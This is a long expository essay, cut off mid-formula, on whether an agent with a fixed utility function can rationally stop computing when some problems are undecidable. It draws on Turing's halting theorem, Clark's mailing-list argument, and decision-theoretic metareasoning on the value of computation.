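# Can an agent with a fixed utility function allocate computation rationally when some problems are undecidable?

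## What is the claim that a fixed goal traps an agent in endless computation?

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a mind with an unalterable goal must eventually take on a problem that never ends, and will never find a reason to stop. The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can tell, for every computation, whether it will finish. If the argument is right, it counts against any plan to make a machine safe or useful by giving it one permanent goal, however well chosen.

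### Utility functions and goals

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, represents what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. Preferences fit this form only if the agent can compare any two outcomes and, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, also prefers A to C. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. A utility function is fixed if the agent never replaces it.

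A goal is narrower than a utility function: it is the particular target an agent is pursuing at a given time. Imagine a research machine whose utility function awards one point for every mathematical question it settles before the year 2100. This month its goal is to settle question A. If it drops A for B because B looks easier, its utility function hasn't changed, because it still awards a point for each settled question. Goal change, in the sense that matters here, would mean replacing the utility function itself, for example with one that awards points for winning at chess. In everyday English, "goal" can mean either the utility function or the current target, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer means.

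### A program that may never stop

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out one after another. It halts if it reaches a point where it has nothing left to do. Some programs obviously halt. Others obviously don't, such as a program whose only instruction is to go back to the start. Here is one that is harder to judge:

1. Set N to 4.
2. Go through every way of writing N as a sum of two whole numbers, and check whether both are prime.
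3. If some pair passes, add 2 to N and return to step 2.
4. If no pair passes, print N and halt.

The program finds 4 = 2 + 2, then 6 = 3 + 3, then 8 = 3 + 5, and so on. Each pass through step 2 takes a finite time, because each number has only finitely many pairs to check, but nobody knows how many passes there will be. The program halts if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and otherwise it runs forever. Goldbach's conjecture, which goes back to a 1742 letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler, is that no such number exists. Computer searches have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would run at least that far.

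Goldbach's conjecture was still open at the start of December 2026. According to *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！进度条已过半* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, volunteers are pooling their AI agents to work on it. By 30 November their project had about 2,500 machine-checked lemmas (auxiliary results toward a proof). The report warns that this is not half a proof, since success still depends on an idea that gets past the central obstacle.

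In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, as 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes. This version uses the Liouville function λ(n), which is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. Every prime has λ = −1, but so do some other numbers, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The weaker conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers with λ = −1. In 2024, the mathematician Alexander Mangerel proved it only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture. GPT-6 Astra's proof covers all even numbers greater than 2 without that assumption, and the proof checker Lean successfully checked it.

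If "prime" in step 2 of the program above is replaced with "a number with λ = −1", the altered program never halts, but nobody knew this until September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the primes, was settled in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it true working with the company's model Claude. A program written to halt only if the hypothesis is false is therefore now known to run forever. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that several groups independently compiled the Lean proof on the day it appeared. Calling a problem "open" describes what people know at a given date, so an open problem may later be solved.

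A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers every question in it correctly in finite time. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can say, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. A single question, such as whether the Goldbach program halts, cannot be undecidable in this sense. Either a program that just prints "it halts" or one that just prints "it never halts" answers it correctly, though nobody yet knows which.

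If a program H could always answer correctly whether a given program halts on a given input, we could use it to build a second program, D. D takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H answers "halts", and halts if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong in either case, so no such H can exist.

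If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops. But no method can confirm that a program will never halt in every case where that is true. Searching for a mathematical proof doesn't always work either. Suppose some reliable set of axioms could prove that every endless program is endless. A machine could then alternate between running a program and searching for a proof that it never halts, and eventually either the program would halt or the machine would find the proof. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any reliable set of axioms, there are endless programs that it can't prove are endless.

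The usual axioms might not settle whether the Goldbach program halts. In that case the conjecture would be true, because a finite calculation could confirm any exception to it. The program would run forever, but no proof from those axioms could show that it does.

### Clark's argument

John K. Clark has been making the argument on internet mailing lists for some 25 years. *Objective morality* (Clark, 1999), an early version posted to a list for enthusiasts of future technology, describes a machine investigating whether an objective morality exists. If one exists but no finite demonstration can establish it, the machine will find neither a counterexample nor a proof. Clark wrote that a designer who ranks this investigation above everything else will send the machine into an infinite loop, and that the machine may not even be able to prove that its search is futile. He concluded that it would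 be unwise to hardwire an AI to keep working on any problem until it finds an answer.

Objective morality is an awkward example because nobody has stated its existence in a form that a program could check case by case. The Goldbach program illustrates the same point without this problem. The point is modest, since Clark in 1999 was warning only against one instruction, "work on this until you have the answer".

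By 2009 he was defending a broader view on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. He now held that the problem was fixed goals themselves. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, objected that an agent can notice a lack of progress and try something else without changing its goals.

The fullest statement is a letter to the journal *Science* by Clark (2024), also posted online as *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. He was answering an article that, as he read it, recommended a virtual shutdown of research on improving AI. In his reply, he discussed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Clark thought such laws could never work, because no intelligence, human or machine, could stay sane with a completely unalterable top goal. The goal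 "could turn out to be impossible or ridiculous", or it could put its owner into an infinite loop. He suggested that boredom evolved for this reason, since a bored creature gives up on a train of thought that seems to lead nowhere and thinks about something more likely to be productive. He added that humans have no unalterable top goal, not even self-preservation.

The Goldbach search also appears in the letter, where Clark uses it to argue instead that if nobody can predict whether so simple a machine will ever stop, nobody will predict how a superintelligent computer will treat humanity. The letter does not connect that example to the passage about sanity. The 1999 post in effect does, and the combined argument is more interesting.

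The clearest case of a fixed goal trapping an agent is one whose utility function gives 1 to any future in which it learns whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and 0 to every other future. Suppose the agent has been searching for a very long time. If it stops for good, it gets 0. If it continues, it has some chance p of finding the answer, so its expected utility is p. However small p has become, it is greater than 0, so continuing is the better choice, and the same will be true every day after. Continuing is correct by the agent's own utility function, even if the agent knows that the search could be endless. A human in the same position would get bored, start to care about something else and stop. Clark thinks any sane mind needs this flexibility.

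A related idea appears in *The Turing Option*, a 1992 novel by Harry Harrison and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An engineer building a robot's mind decides that "we cannot set fixed priorities", because conditions inside the machine will change, so he has the robot learn its priorities from experience. He does this by adding a new fixed goal that makes each of the robot's internal managers spend some of its time learning. The order of the robot's tasks can then change while that goal stays the same.

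*The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), an essay by the neuroengineer Ed Boyden in MIT Technology Review, also predicts that a very intelligent machine might stall, but for the opposite reason to Clark's agent, which cannot let go of anything. With poor motivation, Boyden's machine might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that nothing is worth the effort, and play video games from then on. It might also see so many possibilities that it could not choose among them. Boyden's remedy is motivation that sustains itself as intelligence grows. A mind that could drop any goal would face the problem he describes. The essay does not use the halting problem or support the idea that goals should be changeable.

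### The argument in five steps

Clark never set his reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Some tasks never finish.
2. No general test identifies them.
3. An agent with a fixed goal cannot abandon a task that serves that goal.
4. So the agent will at some point compute forever.
5. Only an agent that can change its goals escapes.

The first two steps are proven mathematics. A program that returns to its own first line is enough to establish step 1, and step 2 is Turing's theorem. The theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, and it rules out a test that is right about every program. The proofs don't settle whether the theorem constrains a physical computer, or an agent that accepts a test that is usually right. They also don't settle what an agent needs to know before it can reasonably quit.

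Step 3 is a claim about how agents work, so no theorem about programs can establish it. The evidence has to come from decision theory and the design of actual systems. It should show whether a given utility function favors continuing or stopping when thinking uses up resources and the agent has other uses for its time. The agent in the Goldbach example cared about nothing else and lost nothing by searching, so it may not be typical. Step 3 is true by definition if "fixed goal" means a target the agent may never drop, but it needs an argument if the term means a fixed utility function.

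Step 4 follows from the first three steps only if we also assume that the agent will actually take on an endless task. Suppose the agent takes on one task after another, can never leave one unfinished, and faces at least a probability ε that each task is endless, whatever came before. The chance that it finishes the first n tasks is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If one task in 1,000 is endless, an agent has less than a 1% chance of finishing 5,000 tasks. But if the agent learns to choose its tasks better, so that the probability of an endless one keeps falling fast enough, it may never take one on. Judging step 4 therefore requires evidence about which tasks agents really face and how they choose them.

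Step 5 claims that changing goals would free the agent and that nothing else would. Testing the first claim requires comparing agents that can rewrite their utility functions with agents that cannot, when both face the same tasks and neither can solve the halting problem. An agent that can rewrite its utility function still has to decide when to do so, and it knows no more than the other agent about whether the answer was one step away. The second claim would be refuted by a single example of an agent that abandons a hopeless search while keeping its utility function. Clark offers boredom as evolution's solution, and research on boredom can help show whether a bored person has come to want different things or has only found a better use for their time.

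## Does undecidability prevent an agent from giving up?

An agent can stop a computation without knowing whether it would have finished, just as a person can leave a bus stop without knowing whether the bus was about to arrive. Clark argues that because no general test identifies endless tasks, an agent with a fixed goal cannot abandon one. This follows only if the agent must correctly determine whether a task is endless before quitting, and Turing's theorem does not imply that it must.

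### What the diagonal proof rules out

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable shows how to construct, for any proposed halting checker, a program on which the checker fails. We can apply this method to a crude checker, H, which runs a program for a million steps. H answers "halts" if the program halts in that time and "runs forever" otherwise.

1. Use H to build the program D from the earlier proof, which does the opposite of whatever H answers about it.
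2. Give D its own text. D calls H, and H starts simulating D running on D's text.
3. The simulated D also begins by calling H, and that call alone takes more than a million steps. H's count runs out first, so H answers "runs forever".
4. D receives this answer and halts. H was wrong.

A better H might give the right answer for this D, but the same recipe then produces a new D on which the better H fails. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the argument works for essentially any notion of computation. It shows that every checker fails on some program, not that there is one program on which every checker fails. The D above is easy to settle by running it until it halts.

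The contradiction also disappears if H may answer "don't know". Suppose H is never wrong when it answers "halts" or "runs forever", and D halts on "don't know". H can't answer "halts" about D, because D would then loop, and it can't answer "runs forever", because D would then halt. So H answers "don't know", D halts, and H's answer isn't wrong. The proof rules out a single program that always gives a definite answer and is always right. Practical checkers don't always give a definite answer, but they are still useful. For example, T2 can automatically prove that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

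Turing (1936) also noted in a footnote that although no general process can classify all machines, one can often classify whole groups of them. He thought it possible that someone could work out the answer in every individual case, though not by one uniform method.

In step 3, H wrongly turned "hasn't halted after a million steps", which was true, into "runs forever". Whether a program halts within a given number of steps is always decidable, because you can run it for that many steps and check. An agent that gives up after a million steps only needs to know that the program hasn't halted by then, so it doesn't need the checker that Turing's theorem rules out.

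### Will this task ever pay off?

Turing's paper never mentions halting. His machines were meant to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number, and he called the defective ones, which print only finitely many digits, "circular". Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar self-referential proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Stephen Kleene's 1952 book, and the published name "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved an equivalent result.

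This is closer to Clark's worry than halting is. A machine that runs forever while settling one question after another isn't trapped. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). If there are only finitely many pairs, the program eventually prints its last digit, then searches larger and larger numbers forever without repeating itself.

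Turing also proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. If that symbol means "I have found the answer", the question becomes whether a task will ever produce an answer. Suppose a machine E could always determine whether a machine ever prints 0. Given any machine M, let M₁ be a copy that replaces M's first 0 with some other mark, let M₂ replace the first two, and so on. If M prints exactly five 0s, M₅ prints none, but if M prints infinitely many, every copy still prints some. Build a machine G that uses E to test M, M₁, M₂ and the rest in turn, and prints a 0 if it finds one that never prints 0. Using E to test G would then determine whether M prints infinitely many 0s. Doing the same for 1s would determine whether M is circular, which Turing had already shown no machine can do in every case.

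### Searching for a proof that doesn't exist

A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms prove neither the statement nor its negation. Proofs are finite strings, so a machine can list them one by one. Turing observed that if every statement or its negation had a proof, such a machine would eventually find it. But Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms leaves some statements independent if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a machine can list its proofs. A machine searching for a proof of an independent statement or its negation runs forever.

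The continuum hypothesis is a real example. It states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, neither refute nor prove it. A machine told to list proofs from those axioms until it settled the hypothesis would never stop. Mathematicians stopped looking for such a proof because they found an argument that the search was futile.

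Clark, in *Re: Immortality* (2000), worried that Goldbach's conjecture might be unprovable, and that if so we would never find out and would keep trying for billions of years. He is right that we couldn't use the axioms in question to prove that they leave the conjecture unsettled. A finite calculation could confirm any counterexample, so a proof that the axioms can't refute the conjecture would also prove it. But an agent could still adopt stronger axioms that settle the question. This would change what it accepts as true, but its utility function could stay the same.

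We may stop working on a problem even without proof that further work is futile. Most mathematicians don't work on Goldbach's conjecture, though they have no proof that it would be futile to do so.

No computable rule can quit on every endless program and never on one that would have halted, because running that rule alongside any program would solve the halting problem. An agent that quits after a million steps will abandon some programs that would have halted, and one that quits only when it has a proof that the program is endless will wait forever on some endless programs. An agent can always give up if it accepts the risk of quitting too early.

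### Real computers have finite memory

Powell's 2009 reply to Clark begins with a different objection, that Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Powell cited a published proof that halting is decidable in principle on a realistic computer. The machine's complete state is its position in the program and the contents of its memory. Without outside input or randomness, each state determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever. With N possible states, it must either halt or repeat a state within N + 1 steps.

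A memory of b bits can hold 2ᵇ different patterns. A program with 10 possible positions and 20 bits of memory has about 10 million states, which a laptop could go through in moments. With 300 bits it has about 2 × 10⁹¹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of patterns in one kilobyte of memory has 2,467 digits. In the post, Powell squares the number of bits instead of using it as an exponent, and suggests that a machine mind could check its own code one function at a time by going through every state, even for functions that use a few megabytes. The correct number of states is far too large for that to be feasible.

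Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Immortality*, had made the same objection to Clark nine years earlier. A Pentium II with 512 megabytes of memory can't store a number above a certain size, so its search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture can't go on forever. A machine with 1,024 megabytes could in principle determine how that search ends. Roughly speaking, it can use half of its memory to simulate the smaller machine and the other half to count steps. But checking the larger machine requires an even larger one, so an agent can't do this for all of its own hardware.

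The method also requires a closed machine, meaning one that receives no outside input. An agent that receives messages or reads a clock can return to an earlier state and then act differently on new input, so a repeated state no longer proves that it is stuck.

So the finite-memory objection is correct, but it helps the agent very little. A search that would take billions of years is as bad for the agent as an endless one. Clark could restate his worry as "the agent may spend all the time it has on one task", which wouldn't depend on Turing's theorem.

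### Boredom is a rule too

Powell's stronger objection was that getting bored and giving up is just another way of noticing a lack of progress and trying something else. He had earlier suggested a separate process that watches the main one, and he saw no computational difference between this and boredom.

We can turn his remark into an argument about two agents. The first, the changer, can replace its utility function. It runs a procedure that takes what has happened so far as input and returns either "keep" or "replace". The procedure has to finish each time, or the changer will get stuck running it. The second agent, the keeper, has a fixed utility function and the same procedure. Whenever the procedure returns "replace", the keeper drops its current task and takes up another that its utility function values. Given the same task and events, the keeper quits at the same step as the changer.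 If the changer's procedure uses coin tosses or a person's advice, the keeper's can too.

The changer has no better information either. It can't determine in general whether the old task would have succeeded, and its new goal may be just as risky. If it stops caring about Goldbach and cares only about finding ever larger twin primes, it may have exchanged one hopeless search for another. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes the broader claim that every autonomous agent faces undecidable questions about whether it will achieve its goals. Its definition of autonomy doesn't mention whether the goals are fixed, so the result, if it holds, applies to changers and keepers alike. The proof is loose, however, because it gives the agent an unlimited tape to write on, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

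### What a defender can answer

One could dismiss the changer by denying that its goals really change. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion about AI goals, one participant argued that if an AI can change its mind about what to value, the process that changes its mind is "the actual fixed value". Another replied that goals aren't just a label for whatever a program does. If a machine built to make paperclips crashes, nobody concludes that crashing was its goal all along. This reply seems right, and a defender of Clark can use it to argue that goal change is real. But the comparison between changer and keeper still holds, because it concerns only when each agent quits.

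An agent that keeps its utility function can run a procedure for deciding when to quit, but it has no reason to obey the procedure if its utility function rewards only settling Goldbach's conjecture, because quitting lowers its expected utility. Changing its goal also lowers its expected utility, since an agent that stops caring about Goldbach is less likely to settle it. An agent that starts with this utility function will therefore replace it only if the designer made boredom override it. The designer could just as easily make boredom end the task. The agent would then sometimes act against its utility function, but an agent that changes its goal also does so at the moment it changes.

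The designer could also choose a utility function that values more than one thing. Clark's 1999 machine got stuck because its designer gave one investigation "priority over everything else". A defender could reply that designers will make such mistakes and that only a changer could recover from them. That worry is about badly chosen goals, and it would apply even if every program were known to halt.

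### Machines that halt by construction

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI systems that always halt, because they were concerned with verification. No program can check, for every possible AI program, whether its outputs will always be acceptable, so they recommended assembling AI systems from parts whose behavior is already proven. A simple neural network always finishes because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might never finish, so its operators cap the number of steps. Even with that cap, an agent that keeps calling the model in an outer loop might run forever. Melo and colleagues would therefore put a counter on the whole agent, or build in a parameter that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave.

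They suggested a limit on the order of 2^80 steps, rather than 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a one-megabit memory. Even 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

They also expressed the requirement as a utility function. The 2024 version penalizes the system for running past its deadline by more than the largest reward it could ever earn. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give a formula:

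U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that depends on how long the system has been running. C must keep rising, and it must exceed every possible reward after some time T. The formula can stay fixed while the agent's reason to stop grows, so the agent's goal doesn't change.

Those two conditions don't guarantee halting. An agent deciding whether to continue weighs the cost that the next step adds, not the total so far. Suppose the largest reward is 1 and C(t) = 2 − 1/t, which keeps rising and exceeds 1 from t = 2 on. The next step then adds a cost of 1/(t(t + 1)). If the chance of success at that step is always twice this amount, continuing is always worthwhile. Yet the chances shrink so fast that an agent starting at t = 2 has a one-in-three probability of never succeeding and never stopping. The exponential cost that Melo and colleagues suggest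 as a practical choice, C(t) = αe^(βt) with positive α and β, avoids this because each step costs more than the one before, until a single further step costs more than the largest reward.

Melo and colleagues explain that halting makes a system's properties checkable in principle, though checking them may take an infeasible amount of computation. They are clear that halting doesn't make the system safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by contrast, argues that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. Even if that's true, a machine forced to halt by a step limit can still run any program up to that limit, so the only generality it loses is the results that take longer.

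An agent can escape an endless search without shutting down the whole machine. It only needs a counter on each task. When the counter runs out, the agent can move on to something else with its utility function unchanged.

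## How does an agent weigh one more step of thinking against its cost?

A step counter makes an agent stop thinking, but someone still has to choose the limit. The agent can use decision theory to derive the limit from its own utility function, by comparing how much further thinking is likely to improve its final decision with how much utility it would lose by thinking longer.

Suppose a driver wants to reach the airport as soon as possible. The main road takes 30 minutes. A back road takes either 20 or 50 minutes, depending on traffic, and the driver thinks these equally likely. The back road averages 35 minutes, so a driver who leaves at once should take the main road. Analyzing the traffic data would show how long the back road will take, but would delay departure by 2 minutes. Half the time, the driver would find that the back road is clear and take it, driving for 20 minutes. Otherwise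 the driver would take the main road, so the average drive would last 25 minutes. The analysis would shorten the drive by 5 minutes on average, for a net saving of 3 minutes after the delay.

If the analysis took 6 minutes, the driver should leave without it. If the back road took either 35 or 50 minutes, even a very quick analysis would waste time, because the driver would choose the main road whatever the result.

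### The formula and where it came from

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from running it, minus what it costs:

value of computation = (expected utility of the best action after computing) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of computing)

The expected improvement is never negative, because the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. A computation therefore has negative value only when its cost exceeds the expected improvement. When one computation leads to others, the improvement is measured after all of them, and the cost is their combined cost.

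*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014, first presented in 2012) traces the idea of valuing computation to Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966. In 1968 James Matheson extended Howard's theory to computation, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search. Unlike a traffic report, the result of a calculation already follows from information the machine has. But the machine is uncertain about the result until it does the calculation, and Howard's theory requires only that uncertainty.

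Good also distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores what the reasoning costs, while Type II takes the cost into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned Type II rationality into a formula for the expected value of computation (EVC):

EVC = [Σ u₀(v′) p(v′ | r′) − u₀(v)] − [uᵢ(r′) − uᵢ(r)]

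Here v describes the result the machine has reached so far, and r the time, memory and other resources it has used. v′ and r′ are their values after more computation. The function u₀ gives the utility of the result, uᵢ gives the cost of the resources, and the sum runs over every result that the extra computation might produce. This form applies when total utility is the utility of the result minus the cost of the resources.

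At about the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the formula into a working control rule for game programs. The program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest value, and when none has positive value, it plays the move that looks best. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from 1990, tested a version of the rule on the board game Othello. The opponent judged positions in the same way but used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. When alpha-beta looked six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight while examining about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it played better, but the saving in computation is substantial.

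### Where the cost comes from

Thinking delays the driver's arrival, and the driver already cares about arriving early. The same utility function therefore measures both the benefit of thinking and the loss from the delay, without a separate preference for thinking less.

Horvitz and colleagues worked through a case with higher stakes. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Delay may lead to cardiac arrest if her breathing is failing, but an unnecessary ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The computer estimates the probability of respiratory failure from a network of 37 medical variables. An exact answer takes nearly half an hour, because the program must solve 144 subproblems at about 12 seconds each. But the program also keeps upper and lower bounds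 on the probability, and in a typical case the gap between them halves every 36 seconds.

Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever the probability of failure is above 0.3. Once the lower bound on that probability passes 0.3, further computation can only delay the recommendation, not change it. In the sample cases that Horvitz and colleagues tried, the program could settle the decision well before it had computed the final probability. They represented the harm of delay by letting the utility of treating a failing patient decline with time, until treatment was no better than none.

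A common simplification is to assume that the cost of a computation depends only on how long it takes. Russell and Wefald made this assumption, according to Liu's (1999) summary in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*. It fits the driver but fits the patient less well, because in the model waiting harms her only if she needs the ventilator.

Thinking can also use energy or expose the agent to danger. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) describes a robot that crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation while it stands and plans. The model treats planning as an action, "stay here and think", and applies the same cost function to it as to movement. The robot does best to plan where radiation is low and then cross the high-radiation areas without pausing.

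Even when no deadline is near, time spent on one problem has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of that time. Hay and colleagues applied this idea to a program that chooses moves in the board game Go by simulating random games. The program could save unused simulations for later moves, so using one now meant giving up its later value. They couldn't calculate that value, so they used a fixed number tuned by experiment. With the number set to 10⁻⁶ per simulation and 10,000 simulations per move, their program won 64% of its games on a small board against a version with the usual rule for allocating simulations. The research machine that earns a point per settled question faces the same kind of tradeoff, since it can't spend the same month on both question A and question B.

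### Thinking as a series of choices

Hay and colleagues gave these ideas an exact form. An agent will choose one of k actions, whose utilities U₁ to Uₖ it doesn't know for certain. All of them lie between 0 and 1. Before it acts, the agent can run computations that give evidence about these utilities. The metalevel decision process, "metalevel" because it concerns decisions about deciding, has four parts:

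- The state is the list of results so far. At the start the list is empty.
- In each state the agent either runs an available computation or stops.
- Running a computation costs c and adds its result to the list. The agent's current beliefs give the probability of each possible result.
- Stopping ends the process. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given the results, and receives that utility.

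A policy is a rule that, in every state, either picks a computation to run or stops. If a policy runs N computations before it stops, its value is the expected utility of the action it finally takes minus c times the expected value of N. The optimal policy has the highest value.

Stopping is one of the agent's options throughout, and its fixed utility function determines when stopping is the best one.

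### Why the optimal policy stops

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy runs a limited number of computations on average. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. If the agent stops now, it gets m, the highest expected utility among its actions.
2. The optimal policy is at least as good as stopping now. So the expected utility of the action it finally takes, minus c × E[N], is at least m.
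3. No amount of computation is better than perfect information. Let M be the agent's expected utility if it could learn every action's exact utility, free of charge, before choosing. The expected utility of the action it finally takes is at most M.
4. Therefore c × E[N] ≤ M − m, which means E[N] ≤ (M − m)/c.

The difference M − m is the value of perfect information. For the driver it is 5 minutes, so if each step of analysis takes a minute, the best policy runs at most five steps on average.

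The optimal policy therefore stops with probability one. If it had any positive probability of computing forever, the expected number of computations would be infinite, and so would the expected cost. Stopping immediately would then be better.

### A worked case

Suppose an agent must choose once between actions A and B, where success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. It knows that A succeeds half the time, but it considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for B. It can simulate B as often as it likes, and each simulation succeeds at B's true rate but reduces the agent's utility by 0.001.

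If the agent chooses now, its expected utility is 1/2. If it knew how both actions would turn out, it would fail only when both fail, which happens with probability 1/4. Perfect information therefore raises its expected utility from 1/2 to 3/4, so the optimal policy runs at most 0.25/0.001 = 250 simulations on average.

We can tighten this bound, because the agent can learn only B's success rate from simulations, not whether B will succeed when it counts. An agent that knew the rate would choose B when it is above 1/2, which happens half the time and gives an average utility of 3/4. Otherwise it would choose A. Its expected utility would be 5/8, an improvement of 1/8, so the average number of simulations is at most 125.

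Hay and colleagues also prove a limit for this problem that holds on every run, not only on average. If A's known success rate is λ, the optimal policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which here is 247. After n simulations with s successes, the agent's estimate of B's rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One more result can move this estimate less as n grows, and the expected improvement from one more simulation is at most 0.25/(n + 3). At n = 247 this bound equals the cost of a simulation, 0.001. From then on, each simulation costs at least as much as it is expected to add, so running more cannot produce an expected net gain.

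### Looking one step ahead

A simpler rule, which Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy, is to continue only if the next computation is worth its cost on its own. In the case just described, this policy stops after a single simulation.

If that simulation succeeds, the estimate of B's rate rises to 2/3. Another success would raise it to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, the same as A's. B would be at least as good as A in either case, so the next simulation can't improve the agent's choice, and the myopic agent stops.

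Two failures in a row, however, would lower the estimate to 2/5 and make A the better choice by 1/10. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so being willing to run up to two more simulations adds 1/60, or about 0.017, to the agent's expected utility, at a cost of at most 0.002. Even an agent that always ran nine simulations before choosing would average about 0.605 after costs, compared with about 0.582 for the myopic agent.

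The myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. If the next computation is worth its cost by itself, stopping can't be optimal, so the optimal policy continues wherever the myopic one does. It often continues in other states too, because changing a decision may take several pieces of evidence. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) had already shown that assuming a single further step is untenable in general, although its Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta.

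*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) points out that the myopic policy is optimal when each computation adds less than the one before. When returns don't diminish in this way, the policy deliberates too little. Their example is an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to justify leaving a city unevacuated, but two or more could be. They trained an agent to estimate the value of a computation by mixing its one-step value with the value of perfect information, and tested it on a yes-or-no prediction with up to 29 observations. Wherever the optimal policy made more than one observation, the trained agent scored between 7% and 36% higher than the myopic policy, and it was never more than about 5% below the optimum.

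Budd and colleagues also note that an agent considering only the next step of planning can't take into account that later thinking will require less computation or be better informed. For instance, a robot may save effort by going to see whether a door is open before planning a route through it.

### Optimal thinking without a fixed limit

The limit of 247 simulations depends on the details of that problem, and Hay and colleagues give an example with no such limit. Action A again succeeds half the time, but B's success rate is now either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each simulated success of B doubles the odds that its rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them. The agent's beliefs therefore depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

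If each simulation costs 0.005, the best policy is to continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1 and to stop when it reaches 2 or −2. An agent that starts at 0 returns to 0 after two simulations if one succeeds and the other fails. The probability of this is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whether B's success rate is 2/3 or 1/3. Hay and colleagues give the probability as 1/3, which doesn't match their own model. The error doesn't affect their argument, which requires only a probability above zero.

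Each pair of simulations ends the process with probability 5/9, so the agent runs 3.6 simulations on average. The probability that it is still going after 2k simulations is (4/9)ᵏ, which is about 1 in 3,300 after 20 simulations. This probability never reaches zero, so the optimal policy has some chance of exceeding any fixed limit on the number of simulations.

Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal policy stops with probability one, which is compatible with the statement in their introduction that it may "compute forever". The agent would never stop if successes and failures alternated without end, and the model allows every finite stretch of such a sequence. But the probability that the numbers of successes and failures stay level through k pairs tends to zero as k grows, so all the sequences on which the agent never stops together have probability zero. Similarly, a fair coin could land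 heads forever, but with probability zero.

The example does refute the idea that a rational agent never spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. After 200 simulations, this agent has spent 1 unit of utility, as much as the best possible outcome would bring. If it has seen equal numbers of successes and failures by then, its beliefs are the same as they were at the start. It can't recover what it has spent, so if the first simulation was worth running, so is the next. The agent still has a 5/9 chance of stopping after the next two simulations, as it has had at every tie, so it isn't trapped.

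### The general form

Charging the same price for every computation is convenient but rarely realistic. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, a paper posted in July 2026, lets both the price and the choice of computations depend on everything that has happened so far. Examining one position in a game, for example, may reveal new positions to examine. The agent tries to keep its total loss low, where loss is the amount by which its final decision falls short, plus the price of its thinking. If H is the history of computations and results, the lowest expected total loss is

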